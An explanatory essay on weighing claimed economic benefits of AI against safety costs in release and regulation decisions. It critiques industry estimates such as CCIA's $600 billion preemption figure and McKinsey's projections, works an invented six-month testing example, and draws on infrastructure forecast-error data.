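# How Much Weight Claimed Economic Benefits of AI Should Carry Against Safety Costs

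## What is being weighed, and who decides

Companies, trade groups and governments often cite projected economic gains when they argue that an AI system should be released sooner or face less oversight. Either change can also increase the harm that AI does, so anyone with the power to approve, delay or restrict a system has to decide how much weight to give the projected gains against the safety risks. Economists and government agencies use cost-benefit analysis to structure such comparisons, but the reliability of the results depends on the quality of the estimates.

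In November 2025, for example, Congress was considering whether to attach to the annual defence bill a provision preempting state regulation of AI, meaning that federal law would override the states' own rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, supported the idea. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Of that, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts with professional-services firms. The other $561 billion would be extra tax revenue, on the reasoning that one national rulebook would speed the adoption of AI, which would raise productivity and enlarge the economy.

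The claim came from a lobby for companies that would have fewer rules to meet, and the decision was up to Congress. The proposal covered all state laws that single out AI, including safety laws such as California's SB 53. As the think tank Brookings explains, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have since enacted oversight laws for the most powerful models too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

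People were still citing the $600 billion estimate a year later. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that it rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. By then the politics had moved against the trade group, and Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the main House bill, had released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The estimate's main weakness as a forecast is that it credits preemption with the whole GDP gain that another forecaster expects from AI. It also leaves out the harm that a law like SB 53 aims to prevent, and better forecasting would not fix that omission.

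### Safety cost and compliance cost

The missing entry is the *safety cost*: the expected harm that faster deployment or lighter oversight adds. "Expected" has its statistical meaning. An analyst multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results, once for each choice:

safety cost = expected harm with the faster or less supervised release − expected harm with the alternative

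Harm that would happen under either choice does not affect the comparison. To compare deaths with money, US agencies generally use a value of $10 million per statistical life. At that value, society would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of one person's death, in an example from the economist Charles Jones (Stanford GSB, 2026). The same arithmetic applies to a small risk spread over a large population, where nobody knows in advance who will die.

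*Compliance cost* is what a developer or user spends to meet a safety rule. Under SB 53, it would include the staff time spent writing and publishing the risk plan. Will Rinehart (2025), who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute, expects compliance costs for AI rules to run into billions of dollars across the economy, though he calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". People call this spending "the cost of safety", which can be confusing because repealing a rule lowers the compliance cost but may raise the safety cost.

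Opponents of regulation usually count more than paperwork among its costs. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, defines the short-run cost of AI regulation as administration plus lost economic output, and the long-run cost as the products and innovations that never appear. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes that if a Colorado law on AI had the same effects nationwide, the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. This estimate follows from a projected 1% fall in productivity, which is separate from spending on compliance. Lost output of this sort belongs in the analysis as an *incremental benefit*, a gain that exists under one choice but not under the alternative actually considered.

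### How cost-benefit analysis works

Suppose a company has finished a new AI model, and a regulator proposes six months of safety testing before release. The company replies that the delay would cost the economy $50 billion.

An analyst lists everything that differs between releasing the model now and releasing it after the test, and puts a money value on each difference where possible. This happens before the decision, so every entry is a forecast. Afterwards, people can observe results only for the chosen option. If the regulator orders the test, nobody will observe the economy in which the model came out six months earlier, so even a careful later review has to estimate that side of the comparison.

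Analysts commonly summarize a proposal by its *net benefit*, which is total benefits minus total costs, or its *benefit-cost ratio*, which is benefits divided by costs. For a single proposal, the net benefit is above zero exactly when the ratio is above one, but the ratio is easier to manipulate. Suppose a safety rule prevents $200 million of harm and costs $100 million, half of it in forgone output. The ratio is 2. If an analyst subtracts the forgone output from the benefits instead of adding it to the costs, the ratio becomes $150 million over $50 million, or 3. The net benefit is $100 million either way.

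Since gains and losses arrive in different years, the analyst also needs a *discount rate*, which converts future money into its value today. An amount that arrives in *t* years, at a rate of *r* a year, has a present value of

amount ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

CCIA's $561 billion is the undiscounted sum of ten yearly amounts that rise from $8 billion in 2026 to $114 billion in 2035, with more than half the total in the last three years. Discounted at an illustrative 5% a year, the same amounts are worth about $398 billion in 2025. Discounting adjusts only for timing, so a forecast that is twice too high remains twice too high after discounting.

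Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis does not easily fit proposals to regulate AI, because the costs and benefits are both very uncertain and some of the possible harm is close to existential. They suggest supplementing it with tools such as break-even analysis, which works out how effective a precaution would have to be to justify its cost. They also propose treating regulation as an investment that a government can expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in.

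### Where the signs reverse

Whether an item counts as a cost or a benefit depends on which proposal is being assessed. In the invented case, the regulator's economists would assess the proposal to require the test, while the company would more naturally assess the proposal to release at once. Both analyses would list the same items, with the costs and benefits switched.

| Item | Proposal: require the six-month test | Proposal: release now |
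|---|---|---|
| Economic gain that the delay would forgo (claimed: $50 billion) | Cost | Benefit |
| The company's spending on the test | Cost | Benefit, as a saving |
| Expected harm that the test would prevent | Benefit | Cost (the safety cost) |

An official analysis of an AI safety rule therefore lists the promised gains from AI under costs and avoided accidents or attacks under benefits. This swap makes no substantive difference if it is done consistently, because the net benefit of requiring the test equals the net benefit of immediate release with the sign reversed.

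Counting forgone economic benefits as a cost of regulation makes two errors easier. The first is failing to correct for optimism. Reviewers have learned to distrust the benefits that a project's sponsor promises, but when the same optimistic forecast is presented as a cost of regulation, they may mistake it for caution. The number and its source are the same, so any correction for optimism must apply in both cases. The second error is double counting. An analyst who adopts Cato's definition has already included the forfeited output in the rule's costs and must not subtract it again from the rule's benefits.

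### Regulators and companies

A regulator judges a forecast made by another party. It usually knows less than the developer about what the model can do and how well it will sell, but it can ask to see the calculations, commission a rival estimate, or refuse to rely on the forecast. It should count the benefits and costs to everyone the decision affects, including people who will never buy the product.

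An AI company deciding whether to release a model judges a forecast that its own staff made. It knows the most about the model, but it also has the largest stake in the result. Its costs and benefits also differ from society's. Revenue won from a competitor is a gain to the company but mostly a transfer for society, and much of the harm from misuse would fall on people outside the company. A company that wants a fair assessment therefore has to create some of the independence that a regulator already has, for instance by giving the forecast to reviewers whose pay and standing do not depend on the launch.

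The same firm can be both a decision-maker and a claimant. Google decides when to release its own models, but in July 2025 it was making claims to a regulator. While agreeing to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it wrote that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion, a year to Europe's economy by 2034, and warned that the EU's AI Act and the code risked slowing deployment.

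Regulators are not always independent of the claim either. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House publication, lists deregulation among the foundations of "American AI dominance". At a G20 session in September 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, argued against any approval system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) reports his reasoning that companies release new models every two months, approvals can take years, and the wait would hamstring innovation. An agency under such a government would be checking a forecast that its superiors favour. Here it would have no figure to check, because the case against delay rested on a general claim about speed.

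### Why count the benefits, and why doubt them

The Harvard economist Jason Furman, in *Regulating AI*, gives the best answer to critics of the industry who would leave projected gains out altogether. He argues that slower AI could mean more cancer deaths if drug discovery comes later, more car accidents if self-driving cars do, and worse schooling for pupils who go without a personal tutor. These are harms to people, and the deaths should be valued at the same $10 million per statistical life as deaths caused by an unsafe system. There is a parallel in medicine, where Amanda Macias (2026), in *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, describes an estimate that speeding up FDA approvals by one year could create more than $10 trillion of value for consumers and producers. An estimate that large needs as much checking as CCIA's, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because the deaths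 of patients waiting for a treatment that works should count against the delay.

Furman also concludes that cost-benefit analysis will produce more net benefit "almost by definition" than the precautionary principle, by which he means delaying AI until somebody proves it absolutely safe. Gibson and Tang disagree, and think it is reasonable for policymakers to err on the side of caution when the harm could be near-existential. Furman's point holds if the estimates are roughly right. But if forecasts overstate the gains, or the analysis omits a harm because nobody can price it, policymakers who maximize the calculated net benefit may choose the worse option.

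There is good reason to fear that the forecasts are too high, because the people who make them tend to gain from approval, while others bear much of the harm if things go wrong. Madison Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing stock-market listings at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they can justify only by continuing to release better models, and that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on expansion over five years. As defenders of the current system say, liability law creates an opposing incentive, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a motive to prevent it. That motive weakens as the possible damage grows, since no firm can pay out more than it owns.

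A forecaster's interest in the outcome is a reason to check the forecast, but it does not make the forecast wrong. The same applies to figures from people whose careers or funding depend on AI being dangerous. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Imas (2026) observe that predictions of growth above 10% a year are common among AI insiders; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15%. Moll and Imas's own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5%. The gap could reflect wishful thinking or insiders' better knowledge of what is coming. Anthropic's own research institute has also published low figures alongside high ones. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models one future in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and another in which growth reaches 15% a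 year. The value of six months' delay would differ enormously between the two, so anyone who states a single figure is already assuming a particular future.

### The order of the steps

The invented case so far has one number, the company's $50 billion. Here is how an analyst can work out how much weight it deserves.

1. Restate the claim as an incremental benefit, meaning what the economy gains from release now that it would not gain from release six months later.
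2. Find out how earlier forecasts of a similar kind compared with results.
3. Use that record to choose a *forecast discount*, the share to take off the projected benefit for expected overestimation. It is unrelated to the discount rate for time.
4. Adjust the forecast discount in the light of the effects that researchers have measured from AI so far.
5. Estimate the safety cost, asking for evidence of the same quality.
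6. Compare the two. If nobody can put a credible probability on a very large harm, calculate how far the test would have to reduce that probability to be worth the delay.
7. Check whether the law, or the company's own policy, limits the risk regardless of the benefit.
8. Choose between release, delay and release in stages, and record the forecast so that somebody can compare it with the result.

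## From a headline figure to the benefit a decision changes

The company's $50 billion in the invented case may be too optimistic, but an analyst first has to find out what the number measures. Most published figures for the economic value of AI describe something much larger than the effect of one decision. Six questions lead from such a figure to the incremental benefit:

1. Is it a potential or a forecast? A potential is what AI would be worth if everyone who could use it did. A forecast has a date and allows for slow adoption.
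2. Does it measure revenue, output or welfare? Revenue is what customers pay, output is what the economy produces, and welfare is how well off people are.
3. Is it gross, or has someone subtracted the losses elsewhere?
4. Does the gain come from AI in general, or from the particular system or rule under discussion?
5. Would the alternative destroy the gain or only postpone it?
6. Who receives it?

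Keeping to this order helps because nobody can work out how much of a gain a delay would destroy without first knowing what the gain consists of.

### McKinsey's $25.6 trillion

In 2023 AEI published an essay opposing both a pause in AI research and regulation before any harm has appeared. As evidence of what caution might cost, it cited a June 2023 study in which the consultancy McKinsey "predicted" that fully deployed AI could add $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. According to the essay, almost all the long-term benefits depend on adopting AI early.

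The range comes from McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* and is the sum of two estimates of potential value. McKinsey values generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code, at $6.1 to $7.9 trillion a year. It values older kinds of AI and analytics, which mostly do numerical prediction and optimization, at $11 to $17.7 trillion. About two-thirds of the headline figure therefore comes from these older technologies, not from the chatbots and language models that people wanted to pause in 2023.

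McKinsey's researchers estimated that 63 business uses of generative AI would be worth between $2.6 and $4.4 trillion a year. They then estimated how the technology would affect more than 2,100 work activities in some 850 occupations, and removed the overlap between the two results. These values assume full use, so the banking estimate, for example, holds if banks fully implement the listed uses. The researchers' dated estimates are smaller and less certain. They expect machines to be able to do half of today's work activities at some point between 2030 and 2060, and generative AI to add between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through 2040. A regulator considering a delay needs a dated estimate, because a six-month delay cannot forfeit a gain that was still twenty years away.

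Press coverage treated this potential value as sales. O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI’s Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts*, wrote that the global AI market "could soon rake in" the whole amount. McKinsey was estimating value to the organizations and economies that use AI, much of which would never become revenue for AI companies. Suppose a firm pays $100 for an AI service that saves it $300 worth of work, and the provider spends $60 on running the service. The provider's revenue is $100, but the two firms together are $240 better off. Revenue can also overstate the benefit of a new service. If a rival's service would have saved the customer $290 at the same price and running cost, the new service adds only $10 of benefit, although its revenue is still $100.

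The $240 also leaves out anyone else the transaction affects. McKinsey's productivity estimates assume that people whose tasks AI takes over move to other work in which they are at least as productive as they were in 2022. If they become unemployed instead, part of the employer's saving is their lost wages. More broadly, output is an imperfect measure of welfare. *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin, 2026), repeats the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that harmful uses of AI can raise measured productivity while making people worse off. For example, if a system manipulates people into buying things they do not want, the purchases still count towards GDP.

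AEI's point about early adoption has some basis in McKinsey's numbers. If generative AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year from 2023 to 2040, labour productivity ends up almost 11% higher than it would have been otherwise. At 0.1 points a year, it ends up less than 2% higher. Much of that gap is delayed gain, because automation still comes in McKinsey's late scenario, only decades later. Looking only at 2040 therefore overstates how much late adoption forfeits. People do go without the extra income in the meantime, and an analyst can estimate that loss by comparing the two paths year by year. Regulation would not account for the whole difference, however. McKinsey names it as one influence on the speed of adoption, alongside investment and companies' deployment decisions, and the productivity range also depends on how well displaced workers find new jobs.

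### Gross figures and double counting

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is recent sales projected over a full year, was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. Restating OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's accounting method had added $20 billion. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

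Neither method is necessarily wrong. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), accounting professor Francine McKenna says the choice depends largely on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. There is no standard conversion between the two methods. The switch raised OpenAI's figure by 40%, while the opposite switch would lower Anthropic's by only 6 to 10%, according to an Axios source. Anyone given a revenue figure as evidence of economic benefit needs to know which method produced it.

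Gross figures are most misleading when someone adds them together. If the cloud provider keeps $20 of the $100 and reports it as revenue too, the two companies show $120 of revenue from a single $100 payment. GDP avoids this by counting each firm's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Regional economists also use a broader measure called "output", which includes the goods and services that firms sell to one another. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank in Colorado, estimated that the state's 2024 AI law would reduce output by nearly $7 billion in 2030 and GDP by a little over $4 billion. Those are two measures of the same loss, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes the larger one.

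### What regulation would cost the economy

Colorado's law requires businesses to manage the risk of discrimination when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and medical care. To estimate its effects, the Common Sense Institute assumed the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries and used a regional economic model called REMI to calculate the consequences, which included the loss of about 40,000 jobs. It chose 1% partly because there was little data and partly to demonstrate that even a small burden would do significant damage. The result therefore describes what would happen if costs rose by 1%, but provides no evidence on whether the law would raise them by that much.

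The Chamber's national estimate of up to $53.7 billion in lost GDP has a similar origin. Crenshaw attributes the 1% fall in productivity behind it to a projection by the Common Sense Institute, but the institute took the 1% from a study of Florida and acknowledged that it was purely an assumption. In the Florida study, the James Madison Institute wrote that "we assumed that businesses would become 1% less efficient" because red tape would prevent them from using AI effectively.

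It is also a large assumption. The Common Sense Institute defends it as similar to outside estimates of the productivity growth AI would bring, which run from 0.1 to 1.5%. That would make the damage from the rules about as large as the entire benefit of the technology, even though the Colorado law leaves most uses of AI alone. A company could still use AI to recommend films or time its marketing emails without meeting any of the new requirements.

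The choice of model matters at least as much. The James Madison Institute assumes a 1% fall in productivity, along with a further loss of productivity among workers, and calculates that Florida would lose $38 billion a year, or nearly 2% of the state's economy. The Chamber also assumes a 1% fall in productivity, but its estimate of $53.7 billion is less than 0.2% of the national economy. As a share of the economy, the Florida estimate is about ten times as high. The extra loss among workers explains some of the gap, but a regulator who saw only one of these studies could not tell how much the result depends on the model.

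Elsewhere in the Colorado study, the Common Sense Institute applies a real finding beyond what it measured. Researchers found that after Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect, the average venture-capital deal in the EU raised 39.6% less money. A drop of that size in Colorado's venture capital would cost the state $143 million of GDP in 2030. The institute then applies roughly the same percentage to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which raises the loss to $5.5 billion. But the GDPR finding was about investment in young companies, and it gives no reason to expect the growth of established ones to fall by the same proportion.

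CCIA's $600 billion estimate is so large mostly because CCIA credits preemption with the whole gain expected from AI. It took the figure for that gain from Penn Wharton, a policy-modelling group at the University of Pennsylvania, which expected AI to add 1.5% to GDP by 2035. The calculation is correct only if state laws would otherwise eliminate AI's contribution. If they would reduce it by a tenth, preemption would bring in $56 billion of extra tax revenue instead of $561 billion.

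CCIA calls its estimate conservative because it used Penn Wharton's forecast, the lowest of the four it considered, but a low forecast for AI does not correct the attribution. In another version of the argument, CCIA used different assumptions about AI's effect on productivity and estimated about $204 billion of revenue over ten years for the same policy, little more than a third of the $561 billion.

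CCIA also describes the loss as largely a matter of timing. It argues that without preemption, adoption would slow and most of the domestic benefits of AI would move beyond the ten-year period that budget analysts use. If state laws delayed the whole path by a full year, each year's extra revenue would arrive a year late, and the last and largest of CCIA's yearly amounts, $114 billion, would fall outside the period. The loss within the ten years would be that $114 billion, or about a fifth of what CCIA claims.

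CCIA counts money going to the Treasury as a benefit. That money is a share of the extra GDP, about $3.2 trillion over the decade, so adding the two together would count it twice. Other estimates measure the losses of one country's companies. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that Europe's rules fall mainly on American firms, whose chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and notes that fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For Microsoft, with revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, the maximum would be nearly $20 billion, while its whole AI business was on course to bring in $13 billion a year. Shareholders would lose money from such a fine, but it moves money from a company to a public budget and uses up almost no resources. Compliance does use up resources, because the staff who work on it could have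 been doing something else. An American trade official might reasonably count both the fine and the staff time as losses, while a regulator that gives equal weight to everyone would count only the staff time.

None of these estimates subtracts the benefits of the rules. The Common Sense Institute states that it mostly leaves out the effect on consumers, whom the Colorado law is supposed to protect from discrimination. Its figures are gross in that sense as well, and an analyst can use them only as one side of a comparison.

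### The innovations that never appear

A cost can be large even if it is poorly estimated. The strongest argument for taking this cost seriously does not depend on any of the numbers above. Joshua Levine made it in a 2025 paper for the Cato Institute on the opportunity cost of state and local AI laws, meaning the value of what people give up because of them.

Levine starts from the possibility that AI is what economists call a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, which changed production in many industries and prompted further inventions. If it is, a rule that makes it harder to experiment with AI can mean losing both the product the regulator is looking at and the successive inventions people would have built on it. Researchers who get a tool two years late start everything that depends on it two years late, and some will have moved on to other work by then.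 Nobody can list these losses, because they consist of things nobody has invented.

Benefits that a rule prevents are easy to ignore. Someone injured by an AI system can complain or sue, but when a patient dies because a rule kept a treatment from being developed, neither the patient nor the official who wrote the rule knows that it was responsible. Levine's examples of lost benefits include a life-saving drug and an early warning of a natural disaster. A regulator who learns only from visible failures will therefore tend to be too cautious, and will have no experience that corrects the tendency. AEI similarly remarks that caution looks "free" but often is not.

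Some of the losses would also be permanent. A large company can spread the cost of an approval process over millions of customers and rely on income from its other products while it waits. A startup may run out of money and close for good before the approval comes through. Knowing this, established firms may lobby for requirements that newcomers cannot meet. Levine is especially worried about rules that would require new approval whenever a developer alters a model or uses it for a new task, because each improvement would then bring another wait.

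His evidence is Europe, which he thinks lags far behind the United States in technology largely because it regulates technology before it causes harm. The seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU. Of the world's 50 largest technology firms, 36 are American and three are European. American startups raised 165% more venture capital than European ones in 2023. These figures show a gap, but they are weak evidence of its cause. Europe also differs from the United States in language, capital markets and the ease of selling across borders, and most of the gap opened before the EU had an AI law. The GDPR studies are better evidence that regulation discourages young companies, because they compare investment before and after a particular rule.

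Some of the unseen innovations would also be bad. Le Quesne and colleagues report Acemoglu's view that, without regulation, private incentives steer AI research towards surveillance and behavioural manipulation, which are profitable but harm everyone else. If he is right, the average value of what a rule prevents is lower than the inspiring examples suggest. It could still be high, and the possibility of losing valuable innovations is a good reason not to treat delay as harmless.

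What the argument cannot do is justify adding an arbitrary amount to an estimate. To include cancelled innovations in a comparison, an analyst needs a reason why this particular delay would end something for good, and a rough probability:

incremental benefit = value postponed + (probability of cancellation × value of what would be cancelled)

Here "value postponed" means the loss from getting the gain later, which is usually much less than the gain itself. The second term will often be large for a permanent licensing system that keeps newcomers out of the market, but usually small for one six-month test of a model from a well-funded company.

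### From $50 billion to $10.5 billion

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company says its new model will add $100 billion a year to the economy at full adoption, so it puts the cost of a six-month delay at $50 billion. For simplicity, we assume that the $100 billion is a welfare gain after subtracting running costs and losses to other people, and that the regulator gives equal weight to everyone who receives it. The analyst still has to account for how quickly people would adopt the model, what other models they could use, and the difference between losing a gain and waiting for it.

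Suppose that the value starts at zero on the day of release and grows in a straight line to $100 billion a year after five years. After *t* years, the model is adding value at a rate of 20*t* billion dollars a year. The total from release until year *T*, for any *T* up to five, is

∫₀ᵀ 20*t* d*t* = 10*T*² billion dollars

The model will not have five years, though. A successor arrives two years after the original release date, whether or not the regulator orders the test, and takes over at once. So the test shortens the time in use from two years to one and a half:

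- Release now: 10 × 2² = $40 billion
- Release after the test: 10 × 1.5² = $22.5 billion

The difference is $17.5 billion. The company got $50 billion by assuming, in effect, that every eventual user would adopt the model on the first day. With gradual adoption, the model's first six months are worth only $2.5 billion. The delay costs more than that because the model loses its last six months before the successor replaces it, when it would have had the most users. Even then, it would be producing value at a rate of only $40 billion a year.

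People can also use the previous model while they wait. If it supplies 40% of the $17.5 billion, the incremental benefit of releasing now is the remaining 60%, or $10.5 billion. That is about a fifth of what the company claimed, before any correction for optimism.

The company could reply that later models build on this one, so a delay now would push all of them back. If that is true, $50 billion is the right figure before subtracting what the previous model supplies. Suppose that each later model continues the climb where the last one left off, so that the company's models together add $100 billion a year after five years and stay at that level. If the whole sequence is six months late, the economy reaches the top six months late and spends six months less there, which costs half of $100 billion. But if the successor keeps to its schedule, the climb returns to its original path after two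 years, and the loss stops at $17.5 billion. The result depends heavily on when the sequence catches up:

| When the sequence catches up | Loss before subtracting the previous model | Loss if the previous model supplies 40% |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $7.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| After 2 years (the invented case) | $17.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| After 3 years | $27.5 billion | $16.5 billion |
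| Never, because every later model is six months late | $50 billion | $30 billion |

A regulator can look for evidence on this point. If the company's researchers can keep training the successor during the test, there is little reason for it to arrive late. But the company may need revenue or usage data from the current model before it can finish the successor. Customers may also adopt the successor faster if they have had two years, rather than eighteen months, to reorganize their work around the current model. In that case, part of the loss would continue after the successor arrives.

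The $10.5 billion figure applies only if the delay cancels nothing permanently. To justify doubling it to account for permanent losses, the company would have to show, for instance, that the test creates a 10% chance of ending something worth $105 billion. That is possible, but the company would need to identify what would end and explain why it could not restart.

A permanent rule requiring six months of testing for every new model, which is closer to what David Sacks opposed at the G20, would instead delay every model. In that case $50 billion would be a fair starting point for the cost, again before subtracting the benefits that older models supply. That figure would cover moving the whole sequence back once, so the company could not claim another $50 billion for each new model, provided it could develop the next one while the regulator tested the last. If development had to stop during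 every test, the delays would add up, making the second model a year late and the third eighteen months late.

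## How past forecasts of benefits compared with results

The $10.5 billion in the invented case still depends on the company's forecast that its model will add $100 billion a year at full adoption. An analyst can judge how far to trust that forecast by looking at how earlier forecasts turned out. A convenient measure is the *outcome ratio*, the actual result divided by the forecast. A ratio of 0.66 means the result was 66% of the forecast, and a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

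Calculating the ratio requires the forecast used at the time of the decision and a later measurement of the same quantity. Few organizations keep the two together, but researchers have found both for hundreds of roads, railways and dams. There is much less data for new technology, and it includes huge overestimates and underestimates.

### Roads, railways and dams

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected records of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They used the estimates officials relied on when they decided to build, since later revisions could not have influenced that decision. They found reliable cost figures for 1,603 projects, benefit figures for 786, and both for only 327.

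The benefit figures measure use, because almost nobody records the full value of a railway over its lifetime. For railways, Flyvbjerg and Bester compared the forecast number of passengers with the actual number in the first year. For other projects, they used the unit the planners had chosen. The last column of the table below is calculated from the averages in the two columns before it.

| Type of project | Projects with benefit figures | Outcome ratio for benefits | Actual cost ÷ forecast cost | Overestimate of the benefit-cost ratio |
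|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 0.42 | 1.41 | 236% |
| Rail | 74 | 0.66 | 1.40 | 112% |
| Tunnels | 23 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 68% |
| Dams | 84 | 0.89 | 1.96 | 120% |
| Power plants | 23 | 0.94 | 1.36 | 45% |
| Roads | 532 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 29% |
| Bridges | 26 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 38% |
| Buildings | 20 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 37% |

Benefits fell short of forecasts on average for every type of project, but often not by much. Roads, which make up two-thirds of the benefit data, attracted 96% of the forecast traffic. For power plants, bridges and buildings, the average shortfall is small enough that it could be due to chance. The worst result, for bus rapid transit (buses running in their own lanes), is based on four projects.

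Flyvbjerg and Bester give two overall averages, 0.94 and 0.83. The lower one weights the eight project types equally, so four bus systems count for as much as 532 roads. The higher one mostly reflects roads because it gives more weight to types with more projects. (Weighting each type by the number of projects in the table gives 0.92, so the published 0.94 may be slightly too high.) The 254 projects that aren't roads average 0.83.

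Individual projects vary far more than these averages. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark produced 90% more benefit than forecast, and a light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany produced 158% more. More than five years after it opened, the Channel Tunnel carried 45% of the train passengers its planners had forecast for the opening year. Even within one type of project, the average depends on which projects are counted. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of 44 urban railways on which ridership averaged only half the forecast. An analyst who used the general rail figure of 0.66 for a new metro line would probably expect too many passengers.

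The true record may be worse than the table shows. Owners of badly performing projects are less likely to release their data, and Flyvbjerg and Bester rejected about half the benefit data they found because of poor quality. They saw no improvement in accuracy over the 86 years.

A first-year count could instead understate later use if people take time to change their habits. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that projects with a weak first year usually stay below forecast, as the Channel Tunnel did for two decades. The issue matters less for an AI model that is soon replaced. In the invented case, a successor arrives after two years, so users who arrive in the fifth year come too late to make the forecast accurate.

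### Why the 50 to 200% figure does not apply to benefits

Flyvbjerg and Bester also report a much larger error in benefit-cost ratios, which planners overestimate by about 50 to 200%, depending on the type of project. That range doesn't apply to a forecast of benefits alone, because much of the error comes from construction costs.

Roads show this most clearly. Actual costs were 1.24 times the forecast and actual benefits 0.96 times, so the forecast ratio of benefits to costs was too high by a factor of

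1.24 ÷ 0.96 = 1.29

That is an overestimate of 29% for roads, and it would still have been 24% if every road had attracted the forecast traffic. For rail the factor is 1.40 ÷ 0.66 = 2.12, an overestimate of 112%. The shortfall in rail passengers alone would produce an overestimate of 52%, more than the 40% from the extra cost alone.

By this calculation, half of the eight types fall below 50%, the bottom of Flyvbjerg and Bester's range. The calculation is only approximate, because the cost and benefit averages come largely from different projects, and a ratio of two averages can differ from the average of many ratios. Still, it is accurate enough to show that the benefit forecast for a typical road needs only a very small correction.

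The percentage by which a forecast is too high also differs from the percentage cut needed to correct it. A forecast that is 200% too high is three times the actual result, so correcting it means cutting it by two-thirds. Cutting it by 200% would turn the benefit into a loss.

For AI, the distinction between costs and benefits is especially important when the model already exists. In the invented case, the company has finished building its model, so any overspending on development is the same whether the release comes now or in six months. Only errors in the estimates of benefits and future costs can change the regulator's comparison of the two release dates.

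### A disappointing project can still be worthwhile

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that cost-benefit analysis, as governments practise it, is "worse than worthless" because it leads them to approve projects they should never have started. This goes beyond the data, because forecast errors measure only how far projects fell short of their forecasts. To judge whether a project should have been started, we also need to know how much benefit was forecast.

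Suppose a government expects a project to cost $100 million and bring benefits worth $200 million. If costs are 1.39 times the forecast and benefits are 0.94 times the forecast, as for the average project in the data, the project costs $139 million and brings benefits worth $188 million. The net benefit is $49 million, about half what the government expected, but the country is still better off. If the forecast benefits were only $120 million, the same percentage errors would result in benefits of $113 million and a net loss of $26 million. To break even with these errors, a project needs a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 1.39 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.48. Rail forecasts have larger errors, so a railway would need a forecast ratio of at least 2.12.

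Nobody can work out from the published data how many of these projects were mistakes, because the data do not include the promised ratios. The cost figures cover construction but not decades of maintenance, and the benefit figures treat every passenger as equally valuable. The data also exclude effects on other people, such as noise or cleaner air. Some of these omissions make the projects look better than they would in a full analysis, and others make them look worse.

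Flyvbjerg and Bester have stronger evidence against a theory from the economist Albert Hirschman. He suggested that planners underestimate both the difficulties and the benefits of projects, so the two errors roughly cancel and ignorance gets good projects started. In 80% of projects in the data, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. Developers of an AI system could make Hirschman's argument by claiming that unforeseen uses will compensate for any exaggeration in the forecast. That sometimes happens, as it did with the Great Belt bridge, but it is not the usual result for public works.

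The same logic applies when an analyst lowers a company's forecast for AI. Even if the actual benefit is half the forecast, it may still be large, and if the safety cost is small, releasing the model may still be the right decision.

### New plants and computer systems

AI companies are selling newer technology than most roads and buildings use, so a study by the research organization RAND of 44 "pioneer" chemical process plants is a relevant comparison. The plants' owners included 3M, du Pont and Texaco. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 21 of the plants were producing less than 75% of their design capacity a year after start-up, and a quarter of the 44 were producing less than 50%. The owners of many of the worst plants permanently lowered their expectations.

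Those plants failed to work as their designers intended, whereas anyone can test a finished AI model before its release. The bigger uncertainty is whether customers will get the promised value from it. Investments in computer systems are a better guide to that, since they also require an organization to change how it works.

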